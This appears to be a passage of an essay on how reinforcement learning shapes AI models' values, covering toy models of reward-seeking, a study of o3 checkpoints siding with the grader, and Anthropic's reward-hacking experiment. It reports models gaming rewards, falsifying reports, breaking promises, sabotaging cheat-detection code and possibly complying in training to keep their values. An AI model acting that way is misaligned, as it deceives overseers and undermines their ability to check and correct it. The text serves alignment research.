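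Oh and colleagues do make a prediction about the sign for styles of answering. If μ is the chance of a correct answer in a given style, and β is the weight of the penalty for moving away from the original model, the best model under RL multiplies that style's probability by

1 + (e^(1/β) − 1) × μ

and then rescales. Suppose a model answers half the time as a mathematician, with 90% accuracy, and half the time as a small child, with 50% accuracy. With β = 0.5, the mathematician's share rises to 62%. A character can fade in this way simply because it is worse at sums.

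### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

An earlier essay, *Physics of RL*, proposes that more varied RL makes reward-seeking more likely and uses a toy model to explain why. The toy model sorts an AI model's attempts at a task into those that involve reasoning about how to earn reward and those that just tackle the task. Each approach has its own success rate, which improves with practice.

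If the success rates are fixed, the standard equation for two competing strategies is

change in p ∝ p(1 − p) × (success with reward-seeking − success without it)

where p is the share of attempts that involve reward-seeking. With success rates of 60% and 40%, the change is proportional to about 0.002 when p is 1% and to 0.05 when p is 50%. A rare habit therefore spreads slowly at first, then about 25 times faster. When success rates can improve, reward-seeking can also win from an equal start if practice improves it more quickly.

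A model trained on many tasks could practise reasoning about reward on all of them, but it practises a task-specific trick only on the task where that trick works. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied the training has to be before reward-seeking takes over. This argument assumes that reward-seeking gives an advantage on average and carries over between tasks at least as well as direct skills do. The essay calls several of its simplifications unrealistic, including the assumption that getting better at a task directly doesn't help a reward-seeking model do it.

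One commenter observed that arithmetic also carries over widely without being a form of reward-seeking. By the same reasoning, honesty could spread through varied training if it helped on enough tasks. In the toy model, whatever is useful in many places has an advantage, and that can include values as well as general skills.

### Siding with the grader

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for this tendency in real training. They took versions of OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, from different stages of one RL run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They made two copies of each version and fine-tuned them on synthetic news articles, textbooks and research papers.

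One copy's documents implied that the grader, meaning whatever scores the model's work, rewards a compact style of Python code called list comprehensions, while OpenAI's leadership prefers ordinary loops. The other copy's documents implied the reverse. The measure was:

grader gap = rate of comprehensions when the grader favours them − rate when the grader favours loops

If the copies used comprehensions 80% and 30% of the time, the gap would be 50 points. The grader's and developers' preferences must conflict. Otherwise, a model that learned only that graders like comprehensions might use them because it inferred that users like them too, or because the documents mentioned them so often.

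The grader gap tended to grow from the early versions to the late ones, including when the documents set the grader against users. When the documents set users against developers, with no grader involved, the gap stayed small and fairly flat. So the grader gap probably didn't grow just because later versions learned the documents better.

The researchers then tested honesty instead of coding style. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but couldn't finish the task without it. In another, it faced negative consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator. The model's beliefs about what the grader rewarded had little effect on the early version's honesty but a large effect on the late version's.

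To check the method, Højmark and colleagues also tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to cheat for reward. Its average grader gap on comprehensions was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. A second model, which seemed to have learned cheating less thoroughly, changed much less.

A test can overstate how well a model's values have lasted. If a model believes that the grader rewards honesty, it can score as well on an honesty test as it did before RL, and the retention formula would give 100%, even though the model's honesty now depends on that belief. A model may also comply during training to keep the values it already has, which would make those values last.

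But the run had no safety training, so the experiment shows a new tendency growing without showing that it can displace a firmly taught value. The experiment also covers only one run of one model, and the researchers didn't test whether any skill became dependent on the grader in the same way.

### When cheating is rewarded

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied what happens when RL rewards cheating. They gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it on real tasks from Anthropic's RL training where such cheating was possible. The model learned to cheat, and around the same time it began to misbehave in other ways, such as cooperating with malicious users and reasoning about harmful goals. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting cheating,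 it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time.

Training rewarded only the cheating, so the wider misbehaviour resembles emergent misalignment. Chat-based safety training then made the model behave well in chat, but much of the misbehaviour remained when it worked as an agent.

When the instructions during RL said that cheating was acceptable, the wider misalignment fell by 75% to 90%, even though the model still cheated almost all the time. The reward was the same with and without this instruction, so it can't fully determine which values a model ends up with. Those values also seem to depend on what the rewarded act implies about the model's character, as the persona account would predict. However, the experiment started from a pretrained model rather than a finished assistant, so it provides more evidence about how a bad trait spreads than about how an established good one is lost.

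### Would a penalised skill fade as fast?

The Price equation applies to skills and values in the same way. If answers that use algebra and honest answers are equally common, and a training step lowers their probability equally, both will decline by the same amount.

Developers seldom penalise algebra, because it helps on many tasks. A skill does get worse when training works against it. Unlearning deliberately trains against knowledge, and training on the short refusals in *Safety Tax* seems to have weakened long reasoning. RL that rewards correct answers may also narrow a skill. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) calls this kind of problem "strategy collapse" and describes the competition between solutions with an equation much like the one for competing strategies.

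Unlearned knowledge often returns, so a penalised skill can disappear from a model's answers while remaining in its weights. A model that can still do algebra when it tries has kept the skill, even if it never does any by default. A penalised value could also remain in the weights, but a value is defined as a tendency to act, so a model that could still be honest but usually isn't counts as having lost that value. This difference in what counts as a loss explains some of the apparent fragility of values.

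A fair test would penalise a capability and a value equally. Researchers could teach a model to answer questions about an invented subject and to admit when it has failed at a task, until it did both equally reliably. They could then use RL to reward wrong answers over correct ones, and false claims of success over admissions of failure, by the same margin. Finally, they could measure what remained of each behaviour with a relearning test, using a copy that had never learned either as the control.
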